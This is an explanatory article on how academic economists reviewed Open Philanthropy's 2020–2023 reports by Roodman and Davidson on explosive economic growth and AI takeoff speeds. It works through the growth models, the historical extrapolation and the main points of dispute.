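# Economists' reviews of the explosive-growth and AI takeoff reports of 2020–2023

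## The three reports and how economists came to review them

Between 2020 and 2023 the American foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, published three long reports on the future pace of economic growth and how artificial intelligence might affect it. David Roodman and Tom Davidson, researchers on the foundation's staff, wrote the reports using the ordinary tools of growth economics but reached conclusions that most growth economists do not. They concluded that the world economy might one day grow by 30% a year instead of 3%, and that AI might go from doing a modest share of mental work to doing all of it within a few years. Academic economists reviewed the reports, especially the second, and several of their reviews are public, along with Davidson's replies.

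The first report, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, came out in June 2020. In it, Roodman (2020) fitted a curve to estimates of gross world product (GWP), the value of all final goods and services the world produces in a year. The estimates run from 10,000 BCE to 2019, and over most of that period the economy grew faster as it grew larger. Extended forward, the curve reaches infinity around 2047, give or take 16 years. Roodman called that future impossible and did not offer it as a forecast. He concluded that a system whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable and could explode or collapse.

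A year later, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) examined whether economic theory gives any reason to expect such an acceleration. Davidson found "explosive growth", defined as GWP growth of at least 30% a year, plausible before 2100, with advanced AI as the likely cause. He put the chance at roughly 30%, but added that on another day he might have said 15% or 60%. He also thought stagnation quite plausible.

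The third report, Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (June 2023), estimated how many years would pass between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. His simulation, based on the computing power used to train AI, gave a median of about three years, with a tenth of the runs under ten months and a tenth over twelve years. AI at the starting point could already add about $10 trillion a year to a world output of about $100 trillion.

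Open Philanthropy funds work to reduce risks from advanced AI, among other causes, and wanted to know how much weight to give that work. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, explained to general readers that the case for this spending is stronger the larger AI's effect on society and the sooner it arrives. In a draft, his colleague Ajeya Cotra had defined "transformative AI" as AI that drives growth in gross world product to 20–30% a year, and gave it about a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and 80% by 2100. Those are high odds for an extraordinary event, so Davidson looked for strong economic reasons to expect growth of around 3% until 2100, because growth that slow would rule out transformative AI in Cotra's sense this century. He did not find any that were strong enough.

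For that purpose, the reports had to show that economics does not rule out the risk, which is what a funder needs to know when deciding whether to take it seriously. An economist reading them is more likely to ask whether it will happen, and this difference probably explains some of the disagreement in the reviews.

### Basic terms of growth theory

GWP is the number of people in the world times their average income. Roodman's series starts with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in total (in 1990 dollars), and ends in 2019 at about $74 trillion, twice the 2000 figure. Economists usually split GWP growth into three parts: growth of income per person in the technologically leading countries ("frontier growth", about 2% a year since 1900), catch-up growth in poorer countries, and population growth.

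A production function is a formula that turns inputs into output. The most common one, the Cobb-Douglas function, reads

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is labour and A is the level of technology. Economists tend to set α near a third, but a half makes the arithmetic easier. Take an economy with 100 machines, 100 workers and A = 1. Its output is √100 × √100 = 100. A second hundred machines lifts output to 141, a third to 173 and a fourth to 200, so that the same addition brings 41, then 32, then 27. These are diminishing returns, and they set in because the number of workers has not changed. Davidson's own illustration uses laptops. A billion good laptops, handed to the workers who would gain most from them, would raise world output. After ten billion, another billion would hardly matter, since there would be nobody left to use them.

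If machines and workers both double, output doubles, say from 100 to 200. Economists call this constant returns to scale. If technology doubles too, output rises to 400. Returns to scale are therefore increasing when technology counts as an input, and much of growth theory is about the consequences.

What follows depends on which inputs are accumulable, meaning that people can enlarge the stock by investing output. Machines are accumulable and land is not. In the standard equation the capital stock gains whatever share *s* of output people invest and loses a fraction δ to wear:

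change in K = sY − δK

Suppose people invest 20% of output and 10% of machines wear out each year. An economy with 100 machines and an output of 100 builds 20 machines and loses 10, so its stock grows by 10%. When it has 400 machines, its output is 200, so it builds 40 machines, loses 40, and stops growing.

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, reviewed the 2021 report in *Comments on GWP Growth*. He wrote that, as a general rule, growth depends on whether the accumulable inputs, taken together, have decreasing, constant or increasing returns. Three imaginary economies with the same starting point, saving and depreciation show how much this matters.

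| Returns to machines | Output | Growth of the stock at 100 machines | Growth of the stock at 400 machines | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decreasing | Y = 10 × √K | 10% | 0% | Growth dies out unless something outside the model sustains it |
| Constant | Y = K | 10% | 10% | Exponential growth |
| Increasing | Y = K^1.5 ÷ 10 | 10% | 30% | Super-exponential growth |

Exponential growth has a fixed percentage rate and therefore a fixed doubling time, about 23 years at 3% a year and a little over two and a half years at 30%. In super-exponential growth the percentage rate rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. An economy that doubled in 20 years, then in 10, then in 5, and so on, would double infinitely many times within 40 years. Growth is called hyperbolic when its rate rises in this way, as a power of output, and a hyperbolic formula fitted to past data can reach infinity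 on a definite date. Real output cannot become infinite, so the practical question is how far an economy could follow such a path before physical or other limits stopped it.

Today's rich economies resemble the first row, with technical progress supplying the outside push. Exogenous growth models assume a rate of technical progress, so the source of growth lies outside the model. Endogenous models are meant to explain that rate, usually through research. Davidson relied most on a type of endogenous model called semi-endogenous, associated with the Stanford economist Charles Jones, in which ideas get harder to find. Each further 1% of progress takes more research than the last, so steady growth needs a steadily growing research effort.

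Labour keeps the economy out of the third row. For most of history, more output led to more people, so labour could be accumulated just as machines can. That link has broken since about 1880, because people in the richer countries have had fewer children as they became wealthier. AI that could do a worker's job would restore it, because AI systems are capital and owners can use profits to build more of them. The second report's main argument is that this would move the world economy into the third row.

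### How the reviews worked

Davidson already had some evidence of what economists expected. In the most comprehensive survey he could find, the experts' mean forecast for growth of world output per head up to 2100 was 2.1% a year, and all of them thought it 90% likely that the average would stay below 5%. He doubted how much this settled, because the survey's organisers had given respondents growth figures for the twentieth century only and no information about AI, and the respondents rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10. The invited reviewers knew the theory and were asked directly about AI's effect on growth.

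An appendix to the archived copy of Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* lists eight reviews that the reviewers allowed to be published. Benjamin Jones, Dietrich Vollrath, Paul Gaggl and Leopold Aschenbrenner reviewed the final version. Korinek, Jakub Growiec, Philip Trammell and Ben Garfinkel reviewed earlier drafts, and Davidson revised the text considerably after some of those reviews. Vollrath's and Gaggl's reviews are unsigned, but they can be identified because the links in the appendix follow the order of the list.

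Some reviewers worked through a questionnaire. Korinek answered questions about whether 30% growth by 2100 was a sensible framing, which considerations were missing, whether the report was right to distrust models that yield steady growth only under very exact conditions, and when anyone should trust models that predict an explosion. The last question was whether publishing some version of the report was the right direction, and he thought it was, with some generalisations and qualifications added. Vollrath answered a later version, which included a question about the probability of explosive growth if AI could replace humans in every task. An email exchange followed, which Davidson sorted by topic. Gaggl and Benjamin Jones wrote free-form reviews. Gaggl's was a letter with one round of replies, and Jones's was an essay that Davidson answered at similar length.

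Korinek's review is the best evidence of what the review process changed, because Davidson marked in it where he had acted on a comment. The draft had focused on whether labour in particular was growing. Korinek suggested asking instead which inputs people can accumulate, now and in the future, and what returns those inputs have together. Davidson liked this and rewrote the report accordingly, so the central idea of the published version, "increasing returns to accumulable inputs", is prominent partly because of Korinek. Korinek also warned that growth models are coarse descriptions of processes nobody fully understands, and Davidson added a caveat that all of them may omit something important. He also clarified his account of exogenous and endogenous growth. A few of Korinek's criticisms therefore apply to the draft rather than the published report.

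Changes after the reviews of the final version were smaller. Vollrath thought the report treated accelerating growth as the default and left sceptics to argue against it. Davidson replied that he had meant to present two trends, the steady growth of the past 150 years and the rising growth of the past 10,000. He thought the abstract might have given Vollrath that impression, and had just edited it. Vollrath then suggested an opening that began from the familiar 2% growth rate.

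### Who the reviewers were

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, was especially well placed to review Davidson's report. He had studied why invention becomes harder as researchers have more existing knowledge to master. With Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones, he had also written *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, the source of the objection that a few tasks machines cannot do will hold back everything else. Davidson's report discusses that paper at length, so Benjamin Jones could skip the general case in his review, *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, and concentrate on examples.

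Vollrath, a mainstream growth economist at the University of Houston, wrote *Fully Grown*, a book about the slowdown of the American economy. Davidson used its data for the years since 2000. Gaggl, a macroeconomist at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, had, like Korinek, been thinking about whether governments could steer innovation towards machines that complement workers rather than replace them.

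Korinek had the longest record on the report's subject. He had drafted a working paper, *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, about economies in which AI systems absorb resources. *Economic growth under transformative AI*, by Trammell and Korinek, had also put the scattered literature on AI and growth into a common framework. Trammell was then a graduate student in economics at Oxford and a research associate at its Global Priorities Institute, according to the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Phil Trammell on Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2021). Growiec, a Polish growth economist, had built a model in which full automation affects growth differently from partial automation, and Davidson used that result to answer the objection that a century of automation had not sped up growth. Garfinkel had studied at length whether growth was accelerating before the industrial revolution,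 and had found very little evidence that it was.

Most of the reviewers had worked on AI and growth before Open Philanthropy approached them. That experience equipped them well to judge the models, but it also makes their willingness to take the question seriously weak evidence of how other growth economists would respond.

### How this differed from refereeing

The foundation that had commissioned Davidson's report sought out the reviewers, and Davidson decided what to do with their comments. A journal editor also chooses referees, but usually keeps their names from the author and can reject a paper that fails to satisfy them. Davidson was free to publish over an objection, and did. He later acknowledged that two reviewers gave explosive growth a much lower probability than he did, and that their arguments had not changed his mind. But the process was unusually open. The objections are public,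 with the reviewers' names and the replies alongside them, whereas referee reports in economics mostly stay in the editor's files.

Reviewers varied in how closely they read the report. The archived version is 95 pages long, with the heavier mathematics in appendices. Gaggl spent about seven hours on it, including background reading, and Korinek wrote that he had not gone through the whole text in detail. A reviewer who did not comment on a particular derivation may therefore not have checked it. Trammell found an error in the proof of the conditions under which a model by Aghion and colleagues produces accelerating growth, and the report links to his corrected version.

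A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum described several reviews of Davidson's report and related Open Philanthropy reports as strongly negative, arguing that nobody who agreed with the reviews would base funding decisions on the reports in the way the foundation's leaders proposed. Davidson thought this description was unfair to the reviewers' overall tone. He valued the reviews because they replaced the worry that he had missed some large consideration with a known list of points on which certain experts still disagreed. Benjamin Jones's review supports either reading. He praised the report's balance and clarity but called 30% growth very unlikely, and the second judgment matters more to a funder.

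### What was never published

The appendix links to Growiec's and Trammell's reviews. It lists none by Charles Jones, although Davidson thanked him for helpful comments alongside Benjamin Jones, Vollrath and Gaggl. The appendix covers only people who gave permission, so he may have declined, or he may have sent informal remarks that nobody considered a review. The lack of a review from him is a real loss because so much of the 2021 report's argument rests on models he designed.

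Roodman posted his technical paper as a draft and invited comments. Charles Jones was among those who commented, but no economist's review of the paper seems to have been published. Economists' public criticism of Roodman's extrapolation comes mainly from reviews of Davidson's 2021 report, which assesses Roodman's model and proposes an adjusted version of it.

The 2023 report also received little public review from economists. Davidson thanked Korinek and Growiec for feedback but didn't indicate what they had said. Only one full set of answers to a reviewer questionnaire is public. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* is detailed and grades each criticism by severity, but its writer responds as someone who follows machine-learning research closely. Its most serious objections concern the evidence about how much computing power AI would need and how hardware and software progress combine.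 The economic half of the 2023 model borrows its treatment of research and automation from the growth literature, and no economist has publicly examined it in comparable detail.

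## Extrapolating ten thousand years of growth

The curve that Roodman fitted to world output comes from an equation in which the economy's growth rate depends on its size:

growth rate = s × Y^B

Y is GWP, s sets the general pace, and B measures how strongly the growth rate responds to Y. If B is zero, output grows exponentially at rate s. Any B above zero gives hyperbolic growth. Roodman (2020) estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the technical paper behind his report. At that value, the growth rate doubles each time output becomes about three and a half times as large.

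The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had already fitted the same equation to world population in 1960. They predicted, not entirely seriously, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by the time Roodman wrote.

### Why output becomes infinite on a definite date

The growth rate is the change in Y per year divided by Y, so the equation also reads

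dY/dt = s × Y^(1+B)

The easiest way to solve it is to follow Y^(−B), which shrinks as output grows. Its rate of change is −B × Y^(−B−1) × dY/dt. Substituting the equation for dY/dt cancels every Y and leaves −sB, a constant. Y^(−B) therefore falls in a straight line from its starting value:

Y^(−B) = Y₀^(−B) − sBt

Y₀ is output today and t is the number of years from now. A line that slopes down at a constant rate reaches zero on a definite date, and Y^(−B), which is 1 ÷ Y^B, can reach zero only if Y is infinite. That happens when t = Y₀^(−B) ÷ (sB). Since s × Y₀^B is simply today's growth rate, g, the result simplifies to

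years left = 1 ÷ (B × g)

With B at 0.55, the path looks like this:

| Growth rate | Years until output is infinite | Output compared with its level at 3% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 6,060 | 1/4,300 |
| 0.3% | 606 | 1/66 |
| 3% | 61 | 1 |
| 30% | 6 | 66 times |
| 300% | 0.6 | 4,300 times |

Each tenfold rise in the growth rate takes a tenth as long as the one before. Going from 0.03% to 0.3% takes about 5,500 years, from 0.3% to 3% about 550, and from 3% to 30% about 55.

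The formula also gives a quick check on Roodman's date. His fitted model put growth in 2020 at about 7%, because it calculates growth from the level of output, not from recent growth rates. At 7%, the time left is 1 ÷ (0.55 × 0.07), or 26 years, which gives 2046, close to his median of 2047. Actual growth before the pandemic was about 3%. At that rate, about 60 years are left, and output would become infinite around 2080. Roodman's model starts from a growth rate that the world has not reached, which shortens the wait by more than half.

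Davidson made this correction more carefully, by starting the model from a realistic growth rate. Roodman's original version gave a median date of 2043 for 30% growth. When Davidson set growth in 2020 at 3.5%, the date moved to about 2075, and at 2%, the rate in the leading economies, it moved to 2110 or later. He warned that these versions might overcorrect if growth in recent decades had been unusually slow.

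New data have also moved the date. When Roodman stopped his series at 2000, the median date for the explosion was 2031. An alternative reconstruction of past output by the economist Brad De Long, also stopped at 2000, gave 2022. Extending Roodman's own series to 2019 moved the median to 2047. Nineteen more years of data therefore postponed the date by sixteen years, which makes it a poor guide to when an explosion might happen.

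### What the random shocks add

The smooth equation leaves no room for plagues, wars or lucky inventions. Roodman's full version adds a steady rate of loss, δ, which is negative, and a random term:

dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δY) dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

Here dW is a random nudge at every instant, and σ sets the size of the nudges. The equation now describes a range of histories that could have followed from the same start. In one, people invent the wheel a thousand years earlier, the extra output speeds up later growth, and the economy takes off long before ours did.

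The change also had a statistical reason. The first two observations in the series are 5,000 years apart, and the last two are nine years apart. The economist Michael Kremer, who fitted a similar equation to population in 1993, attached one random error to each interval, regardless of its length. Roodman's version models how a shock early in an interval affects growth during the rest of it. He chose the exact form of the random term because it let him use a solution from mathematical finance, and he acknowledged that this might misstate how random economic history has been.

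Roodman hoped that adding randomness to the model would make infinite output a possibility rather than a certainty, but it made almost no difference. Starting from output in 2019, the fitted model gives a probability of about 1 in 10^69 that the economy never explodes. The range of 16 years either side of 2047 reflects uncertainty about the model's parameters and assumes the equation has the right form.

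He also tested that form by fitting the model only to data before a given date and comparing the next observation with thousands of simulated continuations. If the equation were right, the actual figures would scatter evenly across the simulated range, but output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th, and the figures since 1990 were low. The model therefore underestimates the industrial revolution and overestimates the slow, steady growth of recent decades, the two episodes that matter most here.

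Roodman's equation does worse on income per person, the quantity growth economists mostly study. When he fitted it to that series, the typical simulated history reached infinity before 6600 BCE. He considered it less suitable for income per person than for total output, because people do not reinvest "income per person" in itself. Even so, a good fit to total output over ten thousand years is largely a good fit to population, since population accounted for most of the growth in output until about 1800.

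### Explosion or collapse

Roodman took the infinity as a sign that the model omits something that becomes important at high growth rates. For instance, inventions take time to spread, but in the model's calculus they spread instantly. Allowing for the delay rules out infinite output but not enormous output. The model also holds saving and investment habits fixed, though people would change them as their circumstances changed.

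Roodman explored the omission of natural resources further than any other. He simulated an economy with labour, capital, skills and technology, then added a stock of resources that renews itself by 0.1% a year and shrinks as production rises. At first the stock grew, which helped production and made the explosion come about a thousand years earlier. But as output shot up, production used up the resources faster than they could recover, and output soon fell to zero. Roodman hoped this was unrealistic, not least because people would probably react. Still, the simulation shows that a model can reproduce the long acceleration without ending in infinity, so the infinity alone is no reason to reject every model of this kind.

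The simulated collapse fits his wider conclusion that this kind of growth is unstable in both directions. He thought AI was the most likely cause of another economic explosion, and he also listed it with pandemics and nuclear war as a possible cause of a collapse.

### How good are the ancient data?

Most of the evidence for a ten-thousand-year acceleration comes from periods with hardly any records. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) examined the population estimates behind Kremer's paper and newer archaeological data. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE all came from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Roodman took his population figures for that period from the same source.

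The income figures in Roodman's series are weaker still. He assumed the starting figure of $400 per person. He also assumed that income rose and fell with population between the few later dates that have published estimates. As a result, income per person in his series declines between 1300 and 1400, when historians think the Black Death raised the incomes of surviving Europeans.

Roodman knew the data were poor. He gave the oldest observations a third of the weight of modern ones, and he reran the model with every figure lowered, then with every figure raised, by a margin that was larger for older figures. The median date moved only to 2050 and 2043 respectively. But this test shifts the whole series in one direction, and errors that distort one date relative to its neighbours are more damaging. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disagreed with much of Garfinkel's paper but accepted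 this point. He noted that if the population estimate for 1 CE were wrong by a factor of 1.5, which is quite possible, the evidence that growth was faster in the following 1,500 years than in the preceding 10,000 could disappear.

Garfinkel thought a one-off change around the industrial revolution fit the evidence at least as well as a long hyperbolic trend. This matters for forecasts because an acceleration that has lasted ten thousand years might well continue, whereas a single transition may be over. When he fitted a growth equation to population before 1700, his estimate of the exponent ranged from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes zero, which would mean exponential growth, and comes close to Roodman's 0.55, so these data hardly help to choose between the two accounts.

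Christiano defended the continuous version on other grounds. He argued that explaining history as a series of separate growth eras takes more adjustable parameters, so that explanation should fit better and deserves less credit when it does. He added that growth rose fairly smoothly after 1500, the only period for which Garfinkel trusted the data. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries would look much the same.

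In his reply, Roodman pointed out that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether growth rises in exact proportion to output, which means B = 1, as Kremer had found. Any B above zero leads to infinity, so evidence against Kremer's value is not evidence against acceleration. Roodman also objected that Garfinkel had not specified how random errors arise, which is necessary for judging how much better one curve fits than another. He conceded much of the main point. He found it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and put significant weight on the possibility that the episodes are all in the past. But he did not think this made the future safe to predict. The economist Robin Hanson had modelled history as a series of growth eras and concluded that in the next one the economy might double in days or weeks.

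Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, later reviewed the dispute in *A note on historical economic growth*. His best guess was that accelerating growth is a reasonable but ambiguous fit to the historical data. That seems about right, but the finding is too weak to support a forecast on its own.

### Ratios and differences

Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy made a simpler argument from the same history. Growth had taken thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%, so another tenfold rise, to 30%, should not be ruled out.

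Benjamin Jones agreed that growth had accelerated, and gave a reason that does not depend on estimates of ancient output. People cannot survive below a certain income. An income five times that minimum, projected backwards at 2% growth a year, falls to the minimum in about 80 years. Modern growth rates cannot have lasted long in the past, because earlier incomes would have been too low to live on.

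He objected to measuring the acceleration as a ratio. Nobody knows the ancient growth rate, and small differences in it change the ratio enormously:

| Assumed ancient growth | Ratio of 3% to that rate | Growth if the same ratio applied again | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 10 | 30% | 2.7 |
| 0.1% | 30 | 90% | 2.9 |
| 0.03% | 100 | 300% | 2.97 |
| 0% | Infinite | Infinite | 3 |

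Jones concluded from history that the growth rate can rise by about three percentage points, but that nothing like a 30-point rise has ever happened.

Davidson accepted that the ratio was sensitive and said he would rely on the argument less, but he did not abandon it. He imagined two economists in 1600 discussing whether growth could reach 3%. One notes that growth has risen tenfold, from 0.03% to 0.3%, and might do so again. The other answers that the only proven rise is about 0.3 percentage points, and that an economy doubling every 25 years is absurd. The second economist reasons as Jones did and turns out to be wrong. Davidson also proposed counting only growth rates that lasted through several doublings of world output, which would stop anyone from picking an arbitrarily low ancient rate to get a huge ratio.

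Davidson's example counts against treating the largest rise so far as the largest possible. It is much weaker evidence about how likely another tenfold rise is, because he chose a date just before growth took off. Von Foerster and his colleagues extrapolated accelerating population growth in 1960, but that growth peaked eight years later. Each side therefore has one historical case in its favour, and neither economist in 1600 could have known whether growth would speed up or slow down.

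### What 30% growth would mean

Jones also thought that 30% annual growth was easier to write down than to grasp. After 25 years, people would be roughly 1,000 times richer (more precisely, about 700 times). Average income in the United States is now about 100 times the minimum needed to survive, so those 25 years would have to bring ten times the gains of all human history.

Davidson replied that the comparison understated past progress. For most of history, better technology supported more people at about the same standard of living, so most of the gain did not raise income per person. He preferred to say that ten years of 30% growth would bring as much technical progress as the last hundred years did, which he still called extreme.

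Jones conceded that he might have overstated the comparison with all of history, and turned to how long such growth could last. If 30% growth lasted a century, people would be 250 billion times richer, which he regarded as practically infinite. A limited period such as a decade seemed more plausible to him. Ten years at 30% multiplies income by about 14. Davidson agreed that such growth becomes less plausible the longer it is supposed to last.

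Jones and Davidson came closer to agreement in this exchange than in any other part of their dispute over history. Jones still thought 30% growth very unlikely, but much of his doubt was about whether it could last for generations. Davidson did not need to defend that, because even a decade of such growth would transform the world.

### Organisms and infants

Two other reviewers used biology to show how extrapolation goes wrong. Korinek noted that organisms were single cells for billions of years, then multicellular life appeared, and eventually the dinosaurs, so the size of the largest organism seemed to grow super-exponentially. Extending that trend would have predicted animals tall enough to reach the moon by now.

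Vollrath used his daughter's weight as an example of extrapolating growth. It tripled during her first year, a growth rate of 200%. Had she kept growing at that rate, she would have weighed about 2.7 billion pounds at 18, instead of a little over 100.

Biologists understand fairly well why children stop growing, and Vollrath argued that such a theory is a far better guide than extrapolating a curve, even if the body's growth depends on finely balanced hormone levels. By analogy, economists should trust their theories of steady growth even though these require rather exact conditions. Korinek was less confident in theory of any kind and saw no guarantee of how long any growth model would hold.

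Korinek thought the industrial revolution was best explained by a structural break, meaning a change in the relationships governing growth. He thought the earlier acceleration might have come from several unrelated processes whose combined result happened to resemble one curve. He would put some weight on exponential growth continuing, some on super-exponential growth, and significant weight on neither pattern holding. He considered super-exponential growth a serious possibility over periods that matter to people, but not forever. Davidson agreed with him.

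Neither analogy shows that economic growth is near its limit. A newborn's future size is predictable because billions of children have already grown up, but there has been only one world economy. Korinek's example is closer because it also concerns a single history with long quiet periods and sudden changes. It gives more reason to be uncertain about the next change than to be confident that none will come.

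### Which trend should be the default?

Much of the disagreement was about which side had the burden of proof. Vollrath thought the natural null hypothesis was that world output would keep growing by 1% to 4% a year, as it has since about 1850, and that anyone who expected 30% had to explain how it could happen. He favored this default because economists have plausible mechanisms for steady growth, whereas he thought the long-run extrapolation had no theory behind it.

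Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy used both the recent trend and the long acceleration as defaults. It gave more weight to the recent trend for the near future, because its data are newer and better, and increasing weight to the long acceleration over longer periods. Before considering any theory, Davidson would neither expect explosive growth by 2100 nor confidently rule it out. He called this the "ignorance story".

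Vollrath is only partly right that the extrapolation lacks a theory. Roodman had shown that his equation is a special case of standard growth models, provided that output feeds back into every input, including population. But the link from output to population broke around 1880. The theory that best supports the old trend therefore also explains why it stopped, which favours Vollrath's default as long as nothing replaces that link.

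Still, Vollrath agreed that nobody can dismiss explosive growth merely because it has never happened. Someone in 1750 with all the available evidence, he wrote, would have predicted zero growth. He added that this is not an argument for explosive growth, and he was right on both points. The history is good evidence that 3% growth is not a law of nature, but we can't use it to determine when growth might reach 30% or how likely that is.

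Davidson reached much the same view of Roodman's model. He thought it was useful as a sign that growth could accelerate dramatically, but otherwise not very informative. He would trust its projections only if something like advanced AI made the workforce grow with output again, so the curve can't be used to predict when such AI will arrive. Korinek made the same point in his review. He wrote that economists could forecast a take-off from past growth only if they found a slow process that had been making machines better substitutes for workers over the past two centuries, and he saw no clear sign of one in the data.

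## Increasing returns when machines can replace workers

Economists can't tell from past growth when machines will become good substitutes for workers, but they can work out how growth would change if that happened. The reviewers accepted Davidson's account of this change more fully than any other part of his argument. The account uses standard growth models but changes one assumption, so that people can build more labour.

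Korinek's rule is that growth fades, holds steady or accelerates depending on whether the accumulable inputs together have decreasing, constant or increasing returns. He also noted that growth accelerates even with constant returns if population keeps growing for reasons outside the economy, because population growth adds to growth the economy could sustain by itself.

Two researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, worked out how returns to scale set the pace of the acceleration. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, assumed that people keep all inputs in fixed proportions. Call the combined quantity of inputs X, and let output be Y = X^d. If d is 1, doubling the inputs doubles output, and if d is 2, it quadruples output. When people invest a share *s* of output in more inputs, X grows at the rate sY ÷ X. Since X equals Y^(1/d), this gives

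growth rate of output = d × s × Y^(1 − 1/d)

Roodman fitted the same equation to ten thousand years of data, with B in place of 1 − 1/d. Any d above 1 makes growth hyperbolic. His estimate of 0.55 for B corresponds to a d of about 2.2.

Returns can be this high because every factory can use the same design at once, while a machine or a worker can be in only one factory at a time. The economist Paul Romer stressed this property of ideas in 1990. Machines and workers alone give a d of 1, but d would be 2 if technology were as easy to accumulate.

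### Ideas that get harder to find

Technology is much harder to accumulate than machines. In the semi-endogenous model of Charles Jones, research works like this:

new ideas = A^φ × R^λ

A is the existing level of technology and R is the number of researchers. If λ is below 1, doubling the researchers less than doubles the flow of ideas, for instance because some duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ combines two opposite effects of past discoveries. They give researchers better tools, which raises φ, but leave fewer easy discoveries to make, which lowers it.

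Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

g = R^λ ÷ A^(1−φ)

When φ is below 1, the bottom of this fraction rises as technology improves, so a fixed number of researchers makes slower and slower progress. Growth stays constant only if the top rises equally fast. With the number of researchers growing at a rate n, the top grows at λn and the bottom at (1−φ)g. Setting these equal gives the steady growth rate:

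g = λn ÷ (1−φ)

The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared American research effort with productivity growth over the twentieth century. Their data imply a φ of about −2 if λ is 1, which makes g a third of n. Technology growth of 2% a year then requires research effort to grow by 6% a year.

Population has never grown that fast, so growth in rich countries must have had other sources. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy cites an estimate by John Fernald and Charles Jones that the rising share of people doing research accounts for 58% of growth since 1950 and better education for another 20%, but neither can rise forever. Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003) explained that permanent growth in such models depends entirely on population, because it is hard to think of anything else that people cannot produce but that can keep growing. In one projection from a semi-endogenous model, income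 per head grows by an average of only 0.45% a year to 2100, even before allowing for slower population growth.

Davidson considered this kind of model about 75% likely to explain recent growth. Such models imply that growth will slow if nothing replaces human researchers.

### How the population feedback ended

As long as output determined population, it also determined the number of potential inventors. The strength of this feedback loop depended on land, the only input people could not increase.

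If land earns a third of all income and population adjusts until income per person returns to subsistence, a 1% improvement in technology supports a population 3% larger. With φ at −2, it also makes the next 1% improvement take 3% more research. The two effects cancel, so growth is steady. If land's share is lower, the same improvement raises population by more than 3% and growth accelerates. Michael Kremer, whose population model Roodman built on, used a third as a high estimate of land's share, based on sharecropping contracts. This feedback between population and technology could therefore have sped up growth even if ideas had always been as hard to find as they are now, though only barely if land's share was close to a third.

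Kremer found some direct evidence that larger populations develop technology faster. He compared five regions that were isolated from one another for most of the past 12,000 years. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. The odds of such a match by chance are 1 in 120, but something other than population may explain it. Eurasia, for example, probably had more plants and animals worth domesticating than Australia.

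Once birth rates fell after about 1880, *n* no longer depended on Y, and Jones's formula then gives steady growth.

Davidson asked whether the acceleration could have ended because ideas became harder to find. Charles Jones's long-run model fits best with a φ of about 0.5, far above the −2 from twentieth-century data. But in the models Davidson examined, growth accelerates at both values if output determines population size, and is steady at both if it doesn't. He concluded that the change in birth rates mattered more. His argument shows that this change would have been enough to end the acceleration, but not that it actually did.

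### When machines do all the work

Davidson imagined that Google announces robots able to do any job more cheaply than a person. Investors can then build workers, and machines and labour become a single accumulable input. Output is

Y = A × K

and the stock of machines grows at the rate sA − δ. Trammell and Korinek gave A a simple meaning here: it is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

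Suppose again that people invest 20% of output and that 10% of machines wear out each year. The economy then grows by 10% a year when A is 1, 30% when A is 2, and 70% when A is 4. A one-off doubling of technology therefore raises the growth rate permanently, whereas in an economy that depends on human workers it would raise output but growth would return to its old rate. If technology improves by 2% a year, A doubles every 35 years, and growth accelerates without any automation of research.

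If machines also do the research, K replaces R in the idea equation. By the same reasoning as before, technology growth then moves towards λ ÷ (1−φ) times the growth rate of machines. But every improvement in A makes machines grow faster, which raises the rate that technology growth is moving towards, so the economy cannot settle at a steady growth rate. This holds for any φ below 1, however negative, as long as more research effort produces at least some more ideas and machines can build their replacements before they wear out.

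The value of φ still affects timing. When machines grow by 10% a year and λ is 1, technology grows by about 3.3% a year if φ is −2, which doubles A in 21 years. If φ is −8, technology grows by 1.1% a year and A takes 62 years to double. Growth accelerates in both economies, but people alive at the start might not notice the acceleration in the second.

How fast an automated economy would grow at the outset depends mostly on what it costs to build a machine that does one person's work. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated this for the United States with technology held constant. Their formula gives the following growth rates when people save 20% of output:

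| Cost of equipment that replaces one worker | Growth of output before depreciation |
|---|---|
| $50,000 | 13% |
| $15,000 | 30% |
| $5,000 | 65% |

Erdil and Besiroglu's own estimate of the cost was $15,000, based on computing hardware prices at the time and a rough figure for how much computation the human brain performs. Growth reaches 30% at almost exactly that cost, so the result is sensitive to small changes. They also assumed that depreciation was too small to matter, but Growiec (2025), in *Hardware, Software, and the Future of Economic Growth*, used a depreciation rate of 31.5% a year for computers. Since AI workers supply 70% of the input in Erdil and Besiroglu's model, that rate would reduce growth by about 22 percentage points, to 8%. This probably overcorrects, because computers lose value largely when better ones appear, and better computers would also make AI workers cheaper.

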